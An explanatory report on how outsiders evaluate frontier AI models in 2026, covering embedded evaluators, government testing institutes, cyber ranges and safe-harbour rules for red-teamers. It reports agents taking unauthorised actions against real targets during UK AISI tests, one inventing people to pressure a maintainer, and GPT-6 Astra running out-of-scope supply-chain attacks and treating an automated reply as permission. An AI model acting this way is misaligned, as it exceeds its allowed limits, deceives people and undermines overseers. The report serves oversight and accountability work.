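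They therefore had AI agents do much of the analysis, which had the omissions and overconfidence described earlier. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that researchers lack good methods for overseeing many agents that work together. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the account of the agents' motives, which required a person or a model to interpret the messages.

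Unlike testers, people investigating an incident already know that something happened, so they don't have to guess which of countless possible behaviours to look for. But somebody must first notice the incident, and a company that chooses which incidents to open to outsiders will shape what they learn. California sued OpenAI in November and alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If that number is roughly right, outsiders have examined very few of the incidents in as much depth as the Hugging Face attack.

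METR proposed rules for such investigations on 28 July, including what investigators should ask, what access they might need and how they should share their findings. In September, its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate about the incident and similar risks across the industry.

### Moving in at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator can start investigating before an incident occurs or a risk report is finished. Its staff can follow up on what they find over weeks or months without negotiating for access to each document.

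Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why. The company wants the public to be able to hold it to account, but it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of that information would help malicious actors or competitors. It would instead show that information to outsiders, who could report their conclusions. The evaluators need expertise in how tests go wrong and should not hold shares in the company.

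In October, Reuters reported in a story carried by NDTV that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish when negotiating terms, and that Anthropic had become more flexible. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture would stay off limits. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings, but it could require narrowly defined redactions, which METR could challenge in public without revealing the redacted material.

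METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can contest.

Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This helps because an outsider may not know which documents to request. Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The two arrangements are similar in access but differ in authority, since a bank can't choose its inspectors or ask them to leave.

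METR published its first high-access assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

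For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. The work may have begun under different terms. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

This is a serious limitation, even if Anthropic had a good reason for it. Details of how a company speeds up AI research could help its rivals do the same, which would hurt Anthropic's business and possibly everybody's safety. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't see it. Outsiders could check the earlier review of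 Opus 4 much more easily, although METR had seen less.

METR staff have also spent weeks at both Anthropic and OpenAI testing the systems that monitor the companies' own AI agents.

### Four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four have quite different tasks.

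Apollo will look for evidence that models could covertly work against their developers, and will check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect such behaviour. It plans two reports, one on what training rewarded and one on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or there is independent proof. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

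METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. It and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a second assessment but have not yet settled its scope.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task). Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it can ask for more access as it goes and will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined. It takes no payment from OpenAI. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

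Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will use the company's software to monitor training runs and help fix unwanted behaviour. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. On the announced terms, it is hard to see Goodfire as an independent check on OpenAI.

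The table compares these terms with Anthropic's. A dash marks a term that none of the accounts above specify.

| Arrangement | Staff and duration | What they may see | Whom they may question | Who may redact | Can they disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier | — | Information for a narrow investigation | — | Anthropic, which must approve publication | — |
| Anthropic, middle tier | — | More than the lowest tier | — | Anthropic | Yes, and challenge them |
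| Anthropic, highest tier (METR) | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, except customer data, privileged material and model architecture | Staff, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | Anthropic, in narrow categories | Yes, and challenge them |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Six people, four months | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | OpenAI, for confidential information | Yes, and explain their effect |
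| OpenAI and METR | — | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | — | — | — |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | OpenAI, for non-public information | Yes, if they meaningfully affect the conclusions |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | — | Model internals and training runs | — | — | — |

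Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. If it found something alarming in such a model, OpenAI and the board committee would hear about it, but the public would not. Outsiders know least about internal models, and METR argued in 2025 that these models could pose dangers before any release.

OpenAI had also said in September that it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This follows the custom in software security. Such a delay makes good sense when readers could exploit a weakness in a filter, but less sense when a model tends to deceive people, because publishing that wouldn't help anyone exploit it and the company may not have a quick fix.

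### Does this match Altman's pledge?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment and give embedded evaluators employee-level access. Many AI safety researchers said the November agreements fell far short of his pledge.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees matter because they tell investigators what the investigation is missing. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. This might well deter employees who are worried about the company.

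Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Nathan Calvin, another critic, called METR's assignment extremely narrow but thought the agreements were a reasonable first step. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would cover less than METR had proposed.

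Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the agreements as a retreat. They had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI said it fired them for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he had watched outside assessors negotiate over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the assessors had to negotiate after Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer. The three have an obvious grievance, but the published terms support their main point.

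OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can get a formal statement from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord of September. Those commitments are looser than Altman's pledge.

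The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it has no reason to understate that access. The lack of standards explains why OpenAI might start cautiously, but Anthropic had come much closer to the same promise a month earlier. OpenAI's agreements still improve on the terms for GPT-5.6 Sol, which let the company block METR's conclusions if they drew on non-public information. A follow-up with Transluce, planned for early 2027 with broader access, will be an early test of whether the relationships deepen as OpenAI expects.

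### What is left for capabilities

Most embedded work examines how models tend to behave and whether safeguards would catch them. None of the four assessments at OpenAI covers whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid.

There are good reasons to begin with propensity. An outside tester with a helpful-only model and enough time can learn a lot about its skill in biology, but nobody outside the company can learn whether training rewarded deception or what agents did last month on the company's own computers. Findings about propensity also affect how far one can trust capability tests. If Apollo found that training had rewarded a model for subverting its developers, a low score on a weapons test would be much less reassuring.

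METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how embedding evaluators could help measure capabilities too. METR's software tasks had become too short and too easy to cheat on to measure the strongest models well. Inside a company, evaluators can instead study how much models speed up researchers' work. This is slower and harder to grade, but it has no maximum score.

Something similar would be useful for biology and hacking. Embedded specialists could test a helpful-only model at several points in training, and spend months on elicitation instead of the days outsiders get. They could also see what the developer's own red team tried and where it gave up. None of the agreements described above gives biology or cyber specialists that kind of access.

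Outside evaluators therefore still study these capabilities mainly by running short tests before release and reviewing what the developer has written. Anthropic is working with the AI business Faculty on model evaluations and adversarial testing, but the partnership is at an early stage. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio is in the lowest of the three tiers, so it needs Anthropic's permission to publish its findings.

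## Government institutes and their contractors

A government tester has no model to sell, and may have information about weapons that AI companies aren't allowed to have. But the American and British institutes can usually test a commercial model only if its developer agrees to give them access.

### What takes a security clearance

People with security clearances have to write and mark the tests of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, and run them where nobody else can read them. If a model explains how to fix a problem in a weapon's design, an outside physicist could judge whether the answer is plausible, but would need to have seen real designs, which are secret, to know whether it would work. The questions can be as sensitive as the answers, because a list of the most important ones would show a foreign weapons programme what to work on.

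Clearances matter less in other fields. Much of what a biological or chemical attacker needs is in published papers, so a non-profit like SecureBio can write hard questions and mark the answers itself. Governments can add what they know about past weapons programmes and what particular groups are trying to make. In hacking, a tester can check an exploit by running it. An intelligence agency may also know whether a hostile state already has the same exploit, which affects how urgent the finding is.

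The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since 2024. Anthropic relies on this testing and wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4 that it runs no such tests of its own. It doesn't publish the NNSA's results.

In August 2025, Anthropic described one product of this work, a classifier that tells worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that Anthropic's engineers were cleared to read, and they tried the classifier on synthetic conversations. Anthropic could therefore develop the classifier without learning the secrets behind the list or showing the NNSA customers' conversations. The public can't check either organisation's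 account of how the models did in the tests themselves.

### Access by agreement

In April 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, agreed with UK AISI to test models jointly and share access to them. That August, the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. By the end of the year, UK AISI had published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. UK AISI expanded its work with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026.

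The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are voluntary, and the companies benefit from them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI had early access and kept testing after the release. Its staff found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they found a way to combine the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. These were flaws in a product, not a dangerous capability, but the case shows the value of giving testers more time, because a team with only a few days might have reported the two flaws as harmless.

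The US government finalised a wider framework for testing advanced models on 3 August 2026. It is voluntary and covers hacking capabilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported the next day that the White House had not released the document, the measures testers would use or a start date. The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Outsiders therefore can't tell what the companies have agreed to or which results would count as alarming.

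The institutes don't need an agreement with the developer to test a model whose weights anyone can download. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, and found it behind the leading closed American models at hacking. UK AISI also reported that month that two other recent open models performed about as well as the best closed models had four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The gap is a rough estimate of how long defenders would have to repair their systems while access to a dangerous model is restricted.

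### From a weak network to a hardened one

A private firm could build hacking tests similar to those UK AISI has published, which don't depend on secrets. The institute's advantages are that developers switch off some safeguards for it, that it has tracked AI models' hacking skills since 2023, and that it works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of Britain's signals intelligence agency that helps defend the country's networks.

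UK AISI's simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Each of these challenges tests one skill, while a real attack needs dozens of steps in the right order. UK AISI therefore builds simulated networks called cyber ranges as well. One called The Last Ones has 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

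The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to. The model did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary computing part, so the result is little evidence of its skill with the equipment. Its results were still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so an attacker with a larger budget might have done better.

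In May, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, ARY News reported. Ten attempts is such a small sample that, if the two checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower results are somewhat better evidence of improvement, because no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

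UK AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that its builders put in no deliberate way to break in, unlike in The Last Ones. The results so far are:

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 | Not finished | — |
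| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | 2 of 10 | — | — |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint (May 2026) | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (December 2026) | — | — | None |
| GPT-6 Astra (December 2026) | — | — | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | — | — | 12 of 12 |

Digital Watch reported the GPT-5.5 result in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and Mathur reported the counts for the Astra models in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra.

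The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-6.2 Astra was also cheap to run, at a median of $168 and 15.4 hours per run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Anyone who had the model without its safeguards could therefore afford to try attacking many networks.

But the test was easier than UK AISI intended, because a setup mistake let the models reach protected systems without first getting through the outer ones. The range had automated protection but no people watching it, and the testers had turned off one of Windows' security features because it didn't work well in the simulation. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The result does weaken the claim that models succeed only against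 undefended networks.

UK AISI has had trouble keeping its forecasts up to date. In November 2025 it estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

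The institute has published less dramatic results in biology and chemistry. Its first trends report, in December 2025, found that some models outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and were bringing advanced laboratory expertise within reach of laypeople, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The trial with 153 novices gives reason to doubt the claim about laypeople for models of that period. The report also found that UK AISI's testers could get around the safeguards of every system they tried, but that the time they needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models.

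### The July 2026 incident

On the morning of 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Staff found that an AI agent in a routine hacking test had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test, which compared two ranges using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure a project's maintainer into accepting code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

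These figures mean that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. The two models can't be compared fairly on these counts because the runs weren't independent, and one bad run could cause others. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

In the Irregular cases, at least some models had unintended internet access. UK AISI, by contrast, allowed internet access on purpose, so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it thought models with alignment training might not need that instruction. In some runs, a badly written prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. But agents also misbehaved in some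 runs with the right instructions.

The software developer Simon Willison wrote that, with an open internet connection and no classifiers, it was entirely unsurprising that the agents attacked real targets. His criticism of the setup is fair. UK AISI also had a recent warning, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in at least four days before the first of the 19 actions. The institute admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved.

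It told the public on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). That was a week after the discovery, about as fast as Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed the Irregular cases. It also planned an outside review by METR and began checking its old tests for similar behaviour.

Tests without internet access can't reveal everything a real attacker could do with a model, which is a reason to run more realistic ones. But the institute took a risk that a maintainer had to deal with without having agreed to it. UK AISI has since decided that testers must justify internet access each time, and it ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

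### A different answer about Astra

UK AISI also used what it had learned from this and earlier incidents to build a better test, a simulation in which a model could attack outside software that it may have believed was real. It tested GPT-6 Astra this way before the release, again with the cyber classifiers off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, although such targets were outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

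When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit, Astra still occasionally completed such an attack. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

In OpenAI's own test with tempting targets, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had ranked the other way round. The two tests used different tasks, so both results could be right. The difference may have arisen because OpenAI had trained Astra to avoid behaviour resembling the Hugging Face attack without changing what it would do in other situations. Anyone who had seen only OpenAI's test would have thought Astra much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

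UK AISI's main doubt about its result is that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. The institute published its account on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. An institute can therefore know about a problem while a model's first customers are deciding how far to trust it.

### Firms and laboratories that work for governments

Governments also rely on outsiders. In February 2025, the US institute chose Scale AI, which sells data and testing for AI models, as its first approved outside evaluator. Under the original plan, developers could volunteer for tests that Scale and the institute designed, and choose whether to share the results with the government.

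Four months later, Meta bought 49% of Scale, the government's approved evaluator, for about $14 billion and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. This meant Scale might test its part-owner's models.

The partnership continued under CAISI's new name and published its first product, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem, described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The government chose the subject. The questions are realistic and ambiguous, since a method for making a useful substance may also make a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were right about half the time, while the best was right about 67% of the time. The models usually answered even when they had identified a question as dual-use, and they weren't more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

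Scale says it has kept the questions private. This protects the test from most developers, but because Meta has a stake in Scale, it matters who at Scale can see the questions and whether anyone at Meta can. There is no evidence that Meta has seen them.

Scale is also an unusual contractor because it works under a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets the US government contribute staff and facilities but not money. Scale presumably gains reputation and an early view of what the government wants to measure. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company couldn't share details of its other work with the institute.

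UK AISI built Zero Energy with SpecterOps, an American security company. It has also worked with Irregular on a study showing that testers need large computing budgets to see what recent models can do. Few firms have the skills for this work, so a government that wants a second opinion on a developer's tests may end up asking the firm that ran them.

The Department of Energy's laboratories have the nuclear expertise, and companies and universities run most of them under contract. In 2024, OpenAI and one of these laboratories, Los Alamos National Laboratory, announced a study of how well models help people with laboratory biology. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the national laboratories for scientific work, including work on nuclear security. A laboratory may therefore be judging the dangers of a product that its own scientists use and want to keep.

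The European Union's AI Office enforces the EU's AI law for general-purpose models. In 2025 it sought bids for about €9 million of technical help with safety, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, and loss of control. The office can demand access to a model, which the British and American institutes cannot do.

A government contractor normally reports to the government, which decides what to tell the developer and the public. If the result is classified, the contractor's staff could commit a crime by revealing it. They are therefore less free to speak than a developer's contractors, who mostly risk being sued and losing future work.

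### Public duty, borrowed models and state secrets

UK AISI does not lose sales when it reports that a model is dangerous, and its record is better than that of any organization that would. It has published results that embarrassed its partners, as well as an account of its own failure that includes numbers outsiders can check.

UK AISI still needs developers to lend it their next models. A developer that dislikes a report can lend the institute a weaker version of its next model, or delay access. There is no public evidence that a developer has punished UK AISI in this way, but the institute couldn't do much if one did. Developers can also have good reasons to attach conditions to access. Three days after UK AISI disclosed its incident, OpenAI said that it would give outside testers of Astra recommended security controls for their riskier work.

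Politics has done more damage in the United States. CAISI has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. In April 2026 it got a new director, who lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and by November CAISI still had no permanent head. It had also stopped publishing its reports on models, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials said the White House had asked staff to report to it informally.

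Critics fear that officials will soften findings to suit the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and money. Both could happen, but without published reports, outsiders couldn't tell whether the critics were right. CAISI is still doing some work. In October it issued advice with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA on preventing and handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

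A government may also want to keep a capability for itself. The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and Britain's signals intelligence agency does both as well. The NSA reportedly used one flaw in Windows for more than five years before it warned Microsoft. Somebody stole the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and in 2017 criminals used it to spread the WannaCry malware, which disrupted British hospitals.

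An agency that learned that a new model could break into hardened systems would face a similar choice between warning the companies whose software was at risk and using the model first. No agency is publicly known to have hidden a model's capability in order to use it first, though a successful attempt would be secret. The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result by telling British organisations to review their defences, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

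The October guidance asks companies to voluntarily share details of incidents and near-misses with CAISI and the NSA. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to reveal a software flaw it has discovered, but officials designed it for individual flaws, not for a model that can find hundreds of them.

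## Researchers with no contract

Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can test it. Academics, security researchers and ordinary users set their own deadlines, and there are far more of them than any company could hire. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists some of what they had found by early 2024. For example, models had weaker safeguards in languages that are rare in their training data, and customers could use a developer's fine-tuning service to remove safety training without the developer noticing.

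Most of the findings on this list concern safeguards. Outsiders have more trouble establishing what a model can do when nothing holds it back.

### What the public product shows

As in any black-box test, a researcher learns little about a model's skill from a refusal.

Outside researchers may also be unable to show sceptics a problem they found only weeks earlier. Cattell and colleagues point out that customers often can't see which version of a hosted model they are using, and that nobody outside the company can reproduce a problem once the company has fixed it.

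The strongest capabilities may not be available to the public. An ordinary account holder couldn't have measured the full hacking ability of Mythos Preview or Astra, because both developers restricted access to it. But if a researcher gets a public product to write a working exploit when it should have refused, they have shown both that the capability exists and that the safeguards failed.

### Models that anyone can download

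Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run their own copy. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues thought that most independent testing involved either OpenAI's models or downloadable ones such as Meta's Llama 2. Researchers liked Llama because they could attack it on their own machines without risking an account suspension.

Open-weight models are much better for testing than hosted ones. A researcher can fine-tune away a model's refusals, then measure the capability directly. Other researchers can repeat the test on an identical file years later. The main limit is the cost of the hardware needed to run the largest models.

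Attackers can take the same steps, and the developer can't stop them by adding a filter or closing an account. Meta reserved the right to end a researcher's access to Llama 2, but ending a licence doesn't delete the downloaded model, and a criminal would ignore the termination.

Open models tend to be behind the best closed ones, so by the time outsiders can measure a capability in an open model, staff at some developer have probably known about it for months. The outsiders' finding is late as a warning, but it is good evidence of what anyone can now do.

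### Obstacles before and after the test

In 2024, the terms of service for the leading AI products prohibited many of the methods independent testers use, such as jailbreaking (writing prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Companies write these terms to deter attackers, but researchers who test the safeguards also violate the terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which tells outsiders how to report security flaws, excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from its scope.

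Companies can enforce their terms by suspending accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest research. Midjourney did this most often. It repeatedly suspended, without warning or explanation, an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised other people's images. Suspended users could lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and bans on their credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. An academic who loses an account may also have to stop unrelated work that depends on it.

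Some researchers respond by choosing milder tests. This particularly hinders the search for dangerous capabilities, because questions about pathogens or malware seem the most likely to get someone banned. The evidence comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, and they admit that it leaves out people who were too worried to start testing.

The legal position is uncertain as well. Two American laws cause most of the concern:

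- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access they were given. A developer might argue that a jailbreak does this.
- Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets a company sue someone who gets around technical measures that control access to copyrighted work.

Companies have used or threatened such claims against security researchers. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to get the case dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But companies can still sue, and the policy defines such research as work on security flaws, so it may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot can explain how to grow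 a virus.

A researcher who gets past these obstacles still has to find someone to report to. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 44% of the vendors it studied had policies that didn't mention AI, while another 39% either dismissed reports about AI or had no reporting channel. Anthropic wants reports, but its disclosure policy and its public bounty policy give different email addresses for reporting a jailbreak.

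A developer may not reply to a report. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, but only as part of its policy on security flaws, and the company alone decides whether a flaw exists. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), people tend either to email a developer and never hear what happened, or to shame the company on social media. Longpre says neither approach ensures a fix.

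### The safe-harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise to protect people who follow agreed rules. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies voluntarily make two such promises.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone for good-faith research that followed its disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the computer-misuse law, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbade the work. Under the technical safe harbour, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer an appeal, and reinstate accounts it had suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would avoid harming users or systems, promptly report what they found, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

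Attackers could claim to be researchers, so Longpre and colleagues propose that protection depend on what people did, judged afterwards, rather than on who they said they were. This works well for lawsuits, because a court can review someone's past conduct. It works less well for account bans, because an attacker who has already got instructions for making a pathogen keeps them after the company closes the account. Their other suggestion, that universities or non-profits vouch for researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse, seems better for the most dangerous subjects. However, it could exclude people without the right connections, which is one of the problems they wanted to solve.

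A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal charges. Nor would it give researchers a helpful-only model or a view of the weights.

### Reports, protections and a coordination centre

In 2025, a group of 34 authors made a broader proposal in a paper called *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise its three parts:

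1. Researchers would use a standard flaw report.
2. Developers would protect good-faith researchers, pay bounties for a wide range of flaws, and let people report anonymously.
3. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected, and set a date for publication when the flaw was sensitive.

The centre would resemble the government coordinator in the IAPS scheme, except that most reports would eventually become public.

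Developers have adopted parts of these proposals. After reading a draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems, such as hidden text that hijacks a customer's AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks don't qualify. OpenAI may pay for other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix, but a dual-use capability usually has no such fix.

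Anthropic promises not to sue people who research security flaws under its rules, but it reserves the sole right to decide whether they acted in good faith. The policy doesn't promise to leave researchers' accounts open. As of May 2026, Anthropic's public bounty excludes jailbreaks and harmful content, though the company pays for some jailbreaks through an invitation-only programme with a non-disclosure agreement. Google's bounty covers three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines, according to the 2026 survey by Longpre and colleagues. Of these three developers, only Anthropic had a form that accepted anonymous reports.

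HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other companies, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. CyberScoop reports that it builds partly on the Justice Department's policy. Adoption is voluntary. HackerOne advises that a company should not be the sole judge of good faith, but companies that adopt the safe harbour can keep their existing scope, so they could still exclude jailbreaks.

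The standard report now exists as FLARE-AI, an online form that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI helped to develop. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that without it, a researcher might spend a day or more telling a dozen organisations about one flaw. When it was released in July 2026, FLARE-AI was a working demo that could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

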